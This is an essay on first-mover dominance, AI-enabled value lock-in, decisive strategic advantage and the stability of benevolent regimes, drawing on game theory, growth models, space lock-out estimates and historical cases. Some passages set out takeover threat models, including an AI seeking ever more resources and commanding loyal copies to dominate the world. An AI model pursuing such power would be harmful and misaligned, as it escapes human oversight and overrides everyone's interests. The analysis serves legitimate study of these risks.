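# First-Mover Dominance, the Entrenchment of Values, and the Stability of Benevolent Regimes

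## The question and its terms

First-mover dominance is the position of an agent that reaches a decisive capability before its rivals and uses the lead to overpower them or stop them catching up. The agent might be a state, a company, a small group or an AI system. Some writers on the long-term future worry that such an agent would also fix its values, so that whatever it happened to want would govern the world for thousands or even millions of years. Political theorists have an older worry that good government tends not to last. Benevolent rulers die or go bad, and agreements among equals break down once some party gains by breaking them. These worries raise the questions of whether the first agent to gain decisive power fixes its values for the long term, and whether cooperative or benevolent arrangements last once they exist. Attempts to answer them draw on game theory, evolutionary theory,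 political science and macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect the very long run.

The questions are distinct because a first mover may fail to entrench anything, though a benevolent winner who ruled forever would settle both. The United States had the world's only atomic weapons from the Trinity test of 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, a little over four years. American officials and scientists worked hard to predict when the monopoly would end, and, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the Soviet bomb surprised even those whose predictions were roughly right. Rockefeller in oil and Carnegie in steel also began with huge leads over competitors, but, as Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *Liberalism Forever*, neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market now. The oil case is weaker evidence than the atomic one, because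 a government far stronger than Standard Oil broke it up, and an agent with truly decisive power would have no such government above it. Even that agent could become unstable internally. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, note that if a state won a race to superhuman AI, it would remain unclear whether it could keep its own internal stability.

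A good arrangement can fail without anyone seizing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe one way this might happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Even if every system does what its user intends, competition could push people to hand a little more control to AI each year, until their institutions no longer respond to them. Values might also become fixed without a takeover. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how norms develop in a population that uses AI frequently, and found a risk of lock-in when the method for aligning AI with human values does not adapt as those values change.

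### Singletons and decisive advantages

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term, "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that does little except guarantee security in the background. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within its reach, because it would then have rivals.

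A singleton can arise without a first mover. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values and everyone who holds them as an "agency" in the broad sense, and the result as a singleton. A moral code could also produce a singleton if it required followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people followed the code and could tell who else complied, outsiders would do better by joining, and the code might spread to everyone.

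All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as ending an arms race that no participant can safely leave on its own. Bostrom thinks they can be good, bad or neutral, and that life originating on Earth will more likely than not form one eventually. The danger is that everything depends on a single system. A badly run state today may lose people to its neighbours, copy them or fall to them, but a bad singleton has no neighbours to provide these checks. The concept leaves open whether the values at the top stay fixed, since a democratic world republic could change its values at every election and remain a singleton.

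A decisive strategic advantage is one way to get there. The term, also Bostrom's, refers to a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination", in the words quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. It is an ability, so an agent can have it and choose not to use it. It also depends on the strength of rivals. Weapons that could defeat every army now in existence might not give a decisive advantage over a rival whose own weapons are six months behind.

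### What it means to lock something in

On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "lock-in" for a condition in which key facts about a society, such as who holds power or which religions dominate, stay the same indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. The opposite condition, "dynamism", is familiar from history, where such facts change over decades, centuries or millennia. This definition of lock-in works as a rough idea, but it runs into difficulty when one asks what keeps the facts in place.

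One answer is that nobody can change them. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, reject this definition because it leaves unclear for whom change must be impossible. A machine built to enforce a constitution and to dislike any amendment might be physically able to amend the text but never do so. Whether change is possible then depends on whether amending the text counts as one of the machine's options, and there seems to be no principled way to decide what counts. The same difficulty arises with human rulers who could alter their society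 but don't want to, an objection raised in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill. Such rulers are among the central cases that people worried about lock-in have in mind, so a definition that excludes them is inadequate.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore define lock-in as a fall in uncertainty. A feature of the long-term future locks in if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Suppose that before a treaty ten value systems each have a 10 per cent chance of prevailing, and that after it one of them has a 95 per cent chance. The treaty has caused lock-in, even if someone still has the formal power to repeal it. Global value lock-in is the special case in which many different values might have ended up guiding powerful actors, but all such actors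 now hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also use the term for episodes that eventually end, provided they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is.

The probabilities in the definition are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, and who still treats things like next year's weather as random. If the definition used just anyone's uncertainty, a society could lock in its future by becoming overconfident. Such an observer is a somewhat strange basis for a definition, but it lets people say sensible things such as "there is a 50 per cent chance that this institution is very stable". The authors admit that the definition has a different weakness. It doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions, which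 most people would fear, from an outcome most would welcome, in which a thoughtful society has reflected for so long that it probably won't change its mind, though it remains willing to.

MacAskill prefers the broader term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, if it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably changes the expected value of the future. Whether a galactic civilisation counts in tens or twelves might be accidental and permanent, but it would fail the third condition. An effect can qualify without freezing institutions in place. If either the United States or China became the world's sole dominant power, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, yet which country won could still affect how well things go a million years later. Lock-in is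 then a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp threshold. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill guesses, without a model, that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through something other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

### Five answers about the long run

Would a first mover's values last? That depends on what happens to intelligent life in general over very long periods, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set out five possible claims about it:

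1. Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years.
2. Darwinian pressure spreads intelligent life through the stars and rapidly moulds it toward maximal reproductive fitness.
3. Moral reflection reliably brings intelligent life to some particular "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
4. The choices of intelligent life remain deeply uncertain, and there is never a time at which the next thousand years are predictable.
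5. It is possible to stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, and in many different shapes, so the long run depends on what happens early.

Who wins an early race matters very much, and for very long, only on the last of these. If extinction is coming regardless, the winner's values die with everyone else's. If fitness or moral reflection determines the long-run outcome, that outcome is much the same whoever wins. And if the future stays unpredictable, the winner's influence fades.

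Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that AGI would make early contingency feasible, through institutions that are staffed by machines and preserve their values with error-correcting copies. They allow that the world might still tend toward extinction, fitness or moral agreement, and think one could make a reasonable case for each. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, because a civilisation with some fixed chance each year of falling into a state it never leaves will, given enough years, fall into one. If that chance is one in ten thousand, the probability of staying out for a hundred thousand years is about one in twenty-two thousand. A critic can reply that the yearly chance may shrink toward zero. But if states that were once quite likely have become permanently improbable, something about the world has already stabilised.

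*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article on whether preventing catastrophe should be the sole priority of people who care about the far future, raises another objection to moral convergence. It asks the reader to imagine an immortal dictator with all the world's power. The dictator might discover what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid finding out, suspecting that the knowledge would motivate them to act on it. This seems right, but it shows only that convergence could fail under a dictator. The more hopeful version of the convergence view concerns open societies with a long time to argue.

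The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of this discussion confuses two processes. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson separates takeover, in which an immortal power with stable values seizes the world and prevents any deviation, from decentralised competition, which in a stable enough environment might make the fittest values the most common. Both end with values that have stopped changing, but under takeover these are whatever values the winner happened to hold, while under competition they are whichever values help their holders multiply.

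Hanson doubts that takeover is likely, and argues that immortality, which machines would have, is not enough for it. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete furiously without any of them ruling the rest. A long life doesn't guarantee constant values either. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries and change their aims greatly. These examples count against inferring stability from immortality alone, but they count less against expecting it from an institution that deliberately checks its members against a stored original, which no city has ever been able to do. Hanson makes a more awkward point about remedies, warning on Overcoming Bias that a central power strong enough to restrain competition between values, so that people have time to deliberate, would also be strong enough to freeze values by decree.

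### Benevolence, equilibrium and selection

A benevolent regime here means an arrangement of power, run by one ruler or many agents, that serves the interests of those subject to it. The term describes the regime's effects on people, so a regime whose well-meaning ruler ruins the country does not qualify, but one whose institutions force a selfish ruler to behave well might. People's contentment is not enough to show that a regime is benevolent, since a ruler who could design the next generation could design it to be content.

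People with different values will apply the word differently. Goldstein and Salib observe that reasonable people disagree about whether the best futures contain an abundance of pleasure, austere virtue or some good that nobody has yet thought of. Such disagreements can decide practical cases. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, governments could form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. Forming it is the worse choice, because it guarantees a value of 0.95, while refusing gives a 99 per cent chance of full value, for an expected value of 0.99. But the 5 per cent figure is a moral judgement. Someone who agreed about every fact but put the loss at half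 a per cent would value the world government at 0.995 and should accept it.

Asking whether a regime will last often means asking whether it is an equilibrium. In game theory, a set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example in which two powers decide whether to race for AGI. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each power does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute these payoffs to people who favour racing, and dispute them, but the structure is very common. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes it among ordinary users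 of AI, who each save effort by delegating as much as possible, and keep doing so while undetected errors spread and the collective result gets worse. A stable equilibrium can therefore be bad, but it can also be good, as when Bostrom's moral code has spread so widely that people do worse by leaving it than by keeping it. Such an arrangement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party with the power to break the rules prefers to keep them, given what the others will do. However, the definition covers only one player changing strategy at a time, so a regime may still fall to five generals who plot together even if none of them could gain by betraying it alone.

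Selection can change a society even if nobody calculates anything. It needs variation, inheritance and differential success: members of a population differ, they pass on their differences, and some of those differences affect how well they survive or spread. If every group held the same values, there would be nothing to select among. If children acquired values at random, the success of their parents' values would not affect the next generation's, and if values had no effect on growth or survival, some would become common only by luck. The members can be genes, firms, customs or whole states, and inheritance can happen through teaching or imitation as well as birth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give agriculture as an example. Farming let larger groups live close together, which favoured hierarchical political organisation, and this probably shifted people's values from egalitarianism toward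 an acceptance of rank. Groups whose values suited these conditions gained influence, and other people adopted practices that worked, without anyone needing to decide that hierarchy was good. Bostrom sees no firm reason to suppose that such pressures always lead to desirable outcomes, and the worst case is an evolutionary future in which competition leads to an outcome almost nobody would have chosen. A singleton could resist these pressures by changing which traits succeed, but whoever controlled it would then be choosing the traits.

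## Whether an early lead becomes dominance

Most early leads in history have not led to dominance. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a lead in AI might, depending on how long the "takeoff" lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the runner-up. The takeoff is the time AI needs to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it lasts days or weeks and the gap is several months, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, others have time to copy the leader, and several projects will probably go through the takeoff side by side. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

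The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite just under four months later. The Soviet lead did not bring world dominance, partly because a satellite doesn't help anyone build a better satellite. But AI that is good at research could speed up work on its own successor. Bostrom adds that large human organisations are weakened by members who have their own aims, and that an AI project might avoid this problem because copies of one system could all share a goal.

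### How growth turns a delay into a gap

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes never changes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, uses the American and British economies as an example. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's today and both keep doubling about every 30 years, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

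A lead can also be measured in time, by how long after the leader the follower reaches the same output. A given delay matters more the faster output doubles. If output doubles every 30 years, a half-year delay leaves the leader about 1 per cent larger than the follower. If output doubled every month, the same delay would leave the leader 64 times as large.

Under faster-than-exponential growth, the growth rate rises as output rises. In a simple version, output equals 1/(t* − t), where t is the date in years and t* is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. If a follower traces the same curve half a year later, it stays half a year behind, but the ratio of the leader's output to its own is 1 + 0.5/(t* − t), which grows without limit as t approaches t*.

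| Years before t* | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

No real economy produces infinite output, so growth must eventually slow, and then the follower catches up. If both economies hit a ceiling at an output of 20, the leader is eleven times as large as the follower when it gets there, and the follower arrives half a year later. The leader is at least twice as large for only about eleven months. It has to use its advantage in that time or make it permanent.

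The usual argument for expecting such growth is that AGI would let people turn output into more labour, which produces more output, which buys still more labour. Davidson finds this persuasive but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the case for research in particular. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort will start growing at roughly the AI rate, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

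They expect the speed-up to be uneven. Mathematics would advance quickly, while drug development would still have to wait for trials. Politics would also stay slow, which helps whoever is in front. They calculate that a tenfold acceleration would have compressed the Cuban missile crisis into 31 hours. If rivals need a year to negotiate an alliance against the leader, they might face a decade's worth of new weapons by the end of it.

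### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. In the model, each economy's growth rate rises with its own output, so the bigger one grows faster. If two economies start at 60 and 40 and follow the same growth law, the smaller has reached only 100 by the time the larger has grown tenfold, to 600. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118, and the leader's share of the total has risen from 60 per cent to 98.

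This works only if the leader, alone or with its allies, starts with more than half of world output. Countries that trade with each other grow more like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it acted alone, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. Together with its allies, it already produces more than half.

Britain's industrial revolution is the standard precedent for a country gaining that much ground. Davidson says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, and calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, says Britain's share rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take some country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. The 95 per cent figure looks too high. If Britain's share rose from 1 per cent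 to 15, its output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76, and reaching 95 would require relative growth of more than 100-fold.

Even 76 per cent would be a huge change. But Britain, the precedent, held a leading position in the world at 15 per cent without ruling it, and other countries then industrialised too. Assadi allows that a future acceleration might also happen in many countries at nearly the same time and leave the balance of power roughly unchanged.

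No country makes everything it needs. Semiconductors are made in steps spread across many countries, and if the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover things like how the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print chips. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the damage. If every country's output fell to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and with very fast growth it might recover within weeks. But this assumes that everyone is damaged equally. If the leader's output fell from 60% of the original world total to 20%, the rest of the world's would have to fall from 40% to below 20% for the leader to keep its majority, and those countries could still trade with each other. The leader's threat to stop trading is therefore weaker than Davidson's argument suggests, unless the leader makes something the others can't do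 without, such as the best AI.

Members of a winning bloc might also worry about each other. If 51 out of 100 equal people can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can do the same next. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that no faction outgrows the rest. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together anyway, and that a single country doesn't have this problem because its government can stop half of its economy from splitting off.

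Davidson thinks it unlikely, though "strikingly plausible", that a company could do all this alone. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and, before losing it, would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of machines and kept its monopoly for nine more months, the machines would have to double in number every month to exceed that total, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson first estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would be far too slow, but later revised the essay to say that AI might be well past AGI by then and the doubling faster. The company would also have to hold off its own government throughout.

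All of these calculations leave out military force, as Davidson says, and output doesn't translate directly into the ability to dominate. On Assadi's figures, North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. A coalition with 5 per cent of the world's output might resist one with 95 per cent in the same way. But if only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

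### Copying, theft and hired talent

The leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can often copy them, which is much easier. Davidson considers this the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century, largely by adopting existing technologies.

Governments have tried to prevent copying before. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater memorized the designs of the cotton machinery, left for America in 1789, and helped set up a mill in Rhode Island. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence details of the American plutonium bomb while working on it, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy.

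AI might be even harder to contain. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. A company that sells access to its model also lets rivals train their own models on its output. Foreign engineers can also take apart exported robots to learn how they work.

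Trade would spread the technology even without spies. Suppose American companies have the best AI. To earn the most from it, they need factories and workers, and most of those are abroad. An American system might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, and Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. If several AI companies compete for the factory's business, the Germans may also keep most of the profit. Washington could forbid such sales, but the United States would lose revenue, and the customers might go to Chinese companies instead.

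Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the spread of technology. A small group that had seized power in that country might make this effort. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to do so, by extending their current restrictions on selling AI chips to authoritarian countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Stewart (2026), in the same newsletter, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers have evaded the restrictions by moving $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

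A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that copying will get harder once AI does the research. No humans would know the important secrets, so rivals couldn't get them by recruiting spies or hiring people away, and a leader with better AI could also defend its computers better. The commenter concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a serious reply to the historical examples, since Slater and Fuchs both carried secrets in their heads. However, it depends on the leader's own systems being loyal and secure, and it doesn't address the robots in Germany. Avoiding both attack and embargo would also be hard for a small nation that everyone else has reason to fear.

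### Locking rivals out of space

A leader that reaches the limits of technology will stop growing, and others will catch up, as in the table's half-year race. It might still stay ahead if it used its lead to claim resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might take 90 per cent of the energy and materials in the solar system, and it would keep that share even after its rivals matched its technology. Its share might be even larger if it could stop others from reaching space.

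The United States is well placed to try. SpaceX launched more than 80 per cent of all mass sent to orbit in 2025, according to *SpaceX and the economics of space* (Pethokoukis, 2026). In the podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack and Davidson discuss how the company's Starship rocket could raise the American share of launch capacity to around 99 per cent. They also ask whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth.

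*Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates the costs of two kinds of lock-out. In soft lock-out, a first mover occupies the best orbits with data centres and claims the best sites on the Moon. This would add about $49–73 billion to a rival's bill for a comparable presence in space, or 5–7 per cent of a $1 trillion project, which would not deter a serious rival. In hard lock-out, the first mover shoots down rockets as they leave the Earth, using interceptors stationed in orbit. This system would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, and $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford it, and is already pursuing a similar system for missile defence, the Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

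However, Stone and colleagues sized that system against today's fixed launch sites, and rivals could launch from elsewhere. They could launch many rockets at once to use up the interceptors, or destroy the interceptors with anti-satellite weapons. They could also use jamming, hacking or ground-based lasers, or strike American launch sites. Or they could threaten war on Earth, where the United States would be as vulnerable as before unless its interceptors could also stop nuclear missiles. Stone and colleagues give about a 10 per cent chance that the balance of power in space will mirror the one on Earth, about an 85 per cent chance of a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still overcome, and about a 5 per cent chance of a decisive advantage.

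Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to lock others out but choose not to use it. If so, even a decisive advantage might not lead to domination. There is one well-known case of a country showing such restraint.

### The American atomic monopoly

During its four years as the only atomic power, the United States didn't conquer the Soviet Union or even force it out of Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union tightened its control there during the monopoly, and when it blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

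Part of the explanation is that the monopoly gave the United States less power than it seems to have. The country had the bomb several years before it was in any position to dominate. It had nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and about fifty in mid-1948. Each one took a large team roughly two days to assemble, only about thirty bombers could carry them in 1948, and American planners had poor information about targets deep inside the Soviet Union. A few dozen bombs of that size could have killed an enormous number of people without stopping the Red Army from marching into Western Europe. By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union around five, so the American advantage was in some ways greater after the monopoly ended.

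Still, some people thought the American monopoly on atomic weapons was enough to make the Soviet Union accept international control of them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening it with war if it refused. The American government proposed international control in 1946, in the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, no country could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused because it wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the United States did not press the matter.

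The United States did not press its atomic lead harder partly because it had just fought a long war, had sent most of its soldiers home, and would have had to attack a recent ally. Many Americans would have found an unprovoked atomic war monstrous. Mistaken forecasts also suggested that the lead would last, so the government saw less need to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA's best guess was mid-1953.

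Bostrom discusses this case in *Superintelligence* and doubts that an AI with a comparable advantage would hold back in the same way. Human governments avoid risks, get confused about what would happen, and have to persuade their own officials and soldiers. They also tend to value each further gain less, so a president who already leads the strongest country on Earth may not think ruling the rest is worth a one-in-five chance of disaster. An AI might want more resources however many it had, and it could command its copies without having to persuade anyone. This seems right about some possible systems, but whether it is true of real ones depends on their goals. A human group commanding an obedient AI would still have human motives but would no longer need to persuade soldiers.

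### Small forces and large empires

The atomic case suggests that even a great technological advantage may be hard to use, but the Spanish conquests in the Americas suggest the opposite. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 600 men, and in August 1521 he took Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in front of an army of tens of thousands, and a year later they were in Cuzco, the Inca capital. Neither Cortés nor Pizarro controlled close to half of local output. If such conquests are possible, the 50 per cent threshold in Davidson's model applies to only one route to dominance, and an agent with better weapons and information might take a shorter one.

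But the Spaniards had a lot of help. Cortés's army at Tenochtitlan consisted mostly of Tlaxcalans and other local peoples who hated the Aztecs and outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. The Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of the city in 1520, killing hundreds, but smallpox then killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war that followed the death of an emperor, probably also from disease. Even then, the conquest of Peru was slow. The Incas besieged Cuzco for months in 1536, and a remnant of their state held out until 1572.

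Disease can't be the whole explanation. In 1511, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured Malacca, one of the richest ports in Asia, with about 1,200 men. No epidemic had weakened the defenders, but he had better ships and guns. Still, Portugal gained a chain of ports this way, not an Asian empire like Spain's in the Americas, so disease, local allies and divided enemies probably explain much of the difference between what Spain and Portugal achieved.

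The conquests are also a worrying precedent because they show that when many people have the means to dominate others, only one of them has to choose to do so. Cortés sailed in defiance of the governor of Cuba, who had tried to cancel the expedition and later sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés defeated that force and recruited most of its survivors. By contrast, a single government decided not to use the atomic bomb against the Soviet Union, and it could enforce that decision.

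The gap between Cortés and the Aztecs, however, was far larger than a few months. The Aztecs had no steel, horses, guns or ocean-going ships, and had never encountered people who did. Spain had no comparable advantage over France, which had the same equipment. If AI developers all follow much the same path a few months apart, Spain and France are the better comparison, unless progress becomes so fast that a few months' lead is equivalent to centuries of earlier progress.

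### Leads between AI developers

Developers are currently very close in capability. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. Eight days later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

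A single score also hides differences between subjects. When GPT-6 Astra first led the index, it set a record in mathematics but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The gap is wider between the top companies and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On cybersecurity tests, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, about six or seven months behind the top closed models.

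Mantell and Stewart use Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to illustrate how much a six-month lead matters. By October the leading models won more than 90 per cent of their games at its basic difficulty, whereas six months earlier they could hardly finish it. A lead of that size is a considerable commercial advantage but far from a decisive strategic one. It would matter more if progress sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure, which also makes the size of a lead harder to judge.

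These comparisons cover only released models. Companies finish models before they sell them, and may keep the strongest for their own use. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon thirteen days before the public got it, and outsiders usually can't tell how long a company has been using a model internally. A company could therefore have a much larger lead than the index shows, or appear to be behind when it has a better unreleased model.

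For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff saw confidential material on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

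Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The company evidently thinks rivals could still copy what it knows. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report can't show whether the company is pulling away. If Anthropic now works at twice its old pace and a rival still works at that old pace, the gap grows every six months by what used to be six months of progress. If the rival has also doubled its pace, it can cover in three months a gap that used to take six.

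## How a dominant power could keep its values fixed

If one country, company or alliance turned its lead into dominance over everyone else, its values could still change. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, officials pursue their own aims, and new conditions make old rules hard to apply. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would let a determined power deal with all of these problems. They consider whether an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and wants to keep it, could pursue one goal for millions of years. Their argument requires AI only about as capable as people, though the institution might need time after the first AGI to develop systems that are stable enough.

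### Storing values in minds

Written rules don't preserve values very well, because their authors can't foresee every case. The Bible's writers, for example, didn't record enough of their views for anyone now to find out what they would have thought about a dilemma that modern technology creates. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind and ask it. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into software (whole-brain emulation), the mind could be a founder's own. If not, it could be an AI system that had studied a huge amount of information about the founders and discussed difficult cases with them at length. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the American Constitution means.

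The method would work for many goals. The stored mind might enforce a ban on certain weapons, protect the privileges of one religion, or do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. It might also make sure voters decide everything else, so a society could have a permanent constitution and still change its laws every year.

### Copies and errors

Computers occasionally corrupt the data they hold, and over millions of years even rare errors would scramble a stored mind. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a yes-or-no instruction, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong by the next inspection. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. Adding more copies reduces this probability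 very quickly.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a fault in one copy doesn't make a fault in another more likely. The last column of the table drops that assumption by adding a 0.1 per cent chance that a single event corrupts every copy at once.

| Copies | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, with a 0.1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
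| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 0.1% |

If the institution keeps nine copies, inspects them every year and repairs the bad ones, it has only about a 1 per cent chance of losing the instruction in a million years, provided the errors are independent. With the common cause, it should expect to lose the instruction within about a thousand years, however many copies it keeps.

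Engineers have better methods than plain repetition. The noisy channel theorem, a result in information theory, implies that using a fixed multiple of the storage space can make the chance of error in long messages as small as one likes. Calculations need protection too, because an error at one step can spread to the next. A computer can run each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making a calculation a thousand times longer always adds the same amount of hardware.

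Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that only small hardware faults can fairly be assumed to be independent of one another. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every bit in it, so the institution would have to store copies all over the Earth and eventually in space. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Distance helps less against software flaws. Nine identical minds in nine countries would all fall for the same misleading argument, so a vote among them would be little better than asking one. A skilled hacker could exploit such a shared flaw, and cybersecurity is the main uncertainty the three authors mention about how much control a dominant institution would need.

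### Staff who share the goal

A stored mind needs others to carry out its decisions. Human rulers depend on soldiers, officials and engineers, and a coup usually succeeds because some of them join it or stand aside. An institution that gave all these jobs to AI systems that shared its goal would have no staff who would defect. This would hold even if the systems made mistakes, as long as they never tried to undermine the institution.

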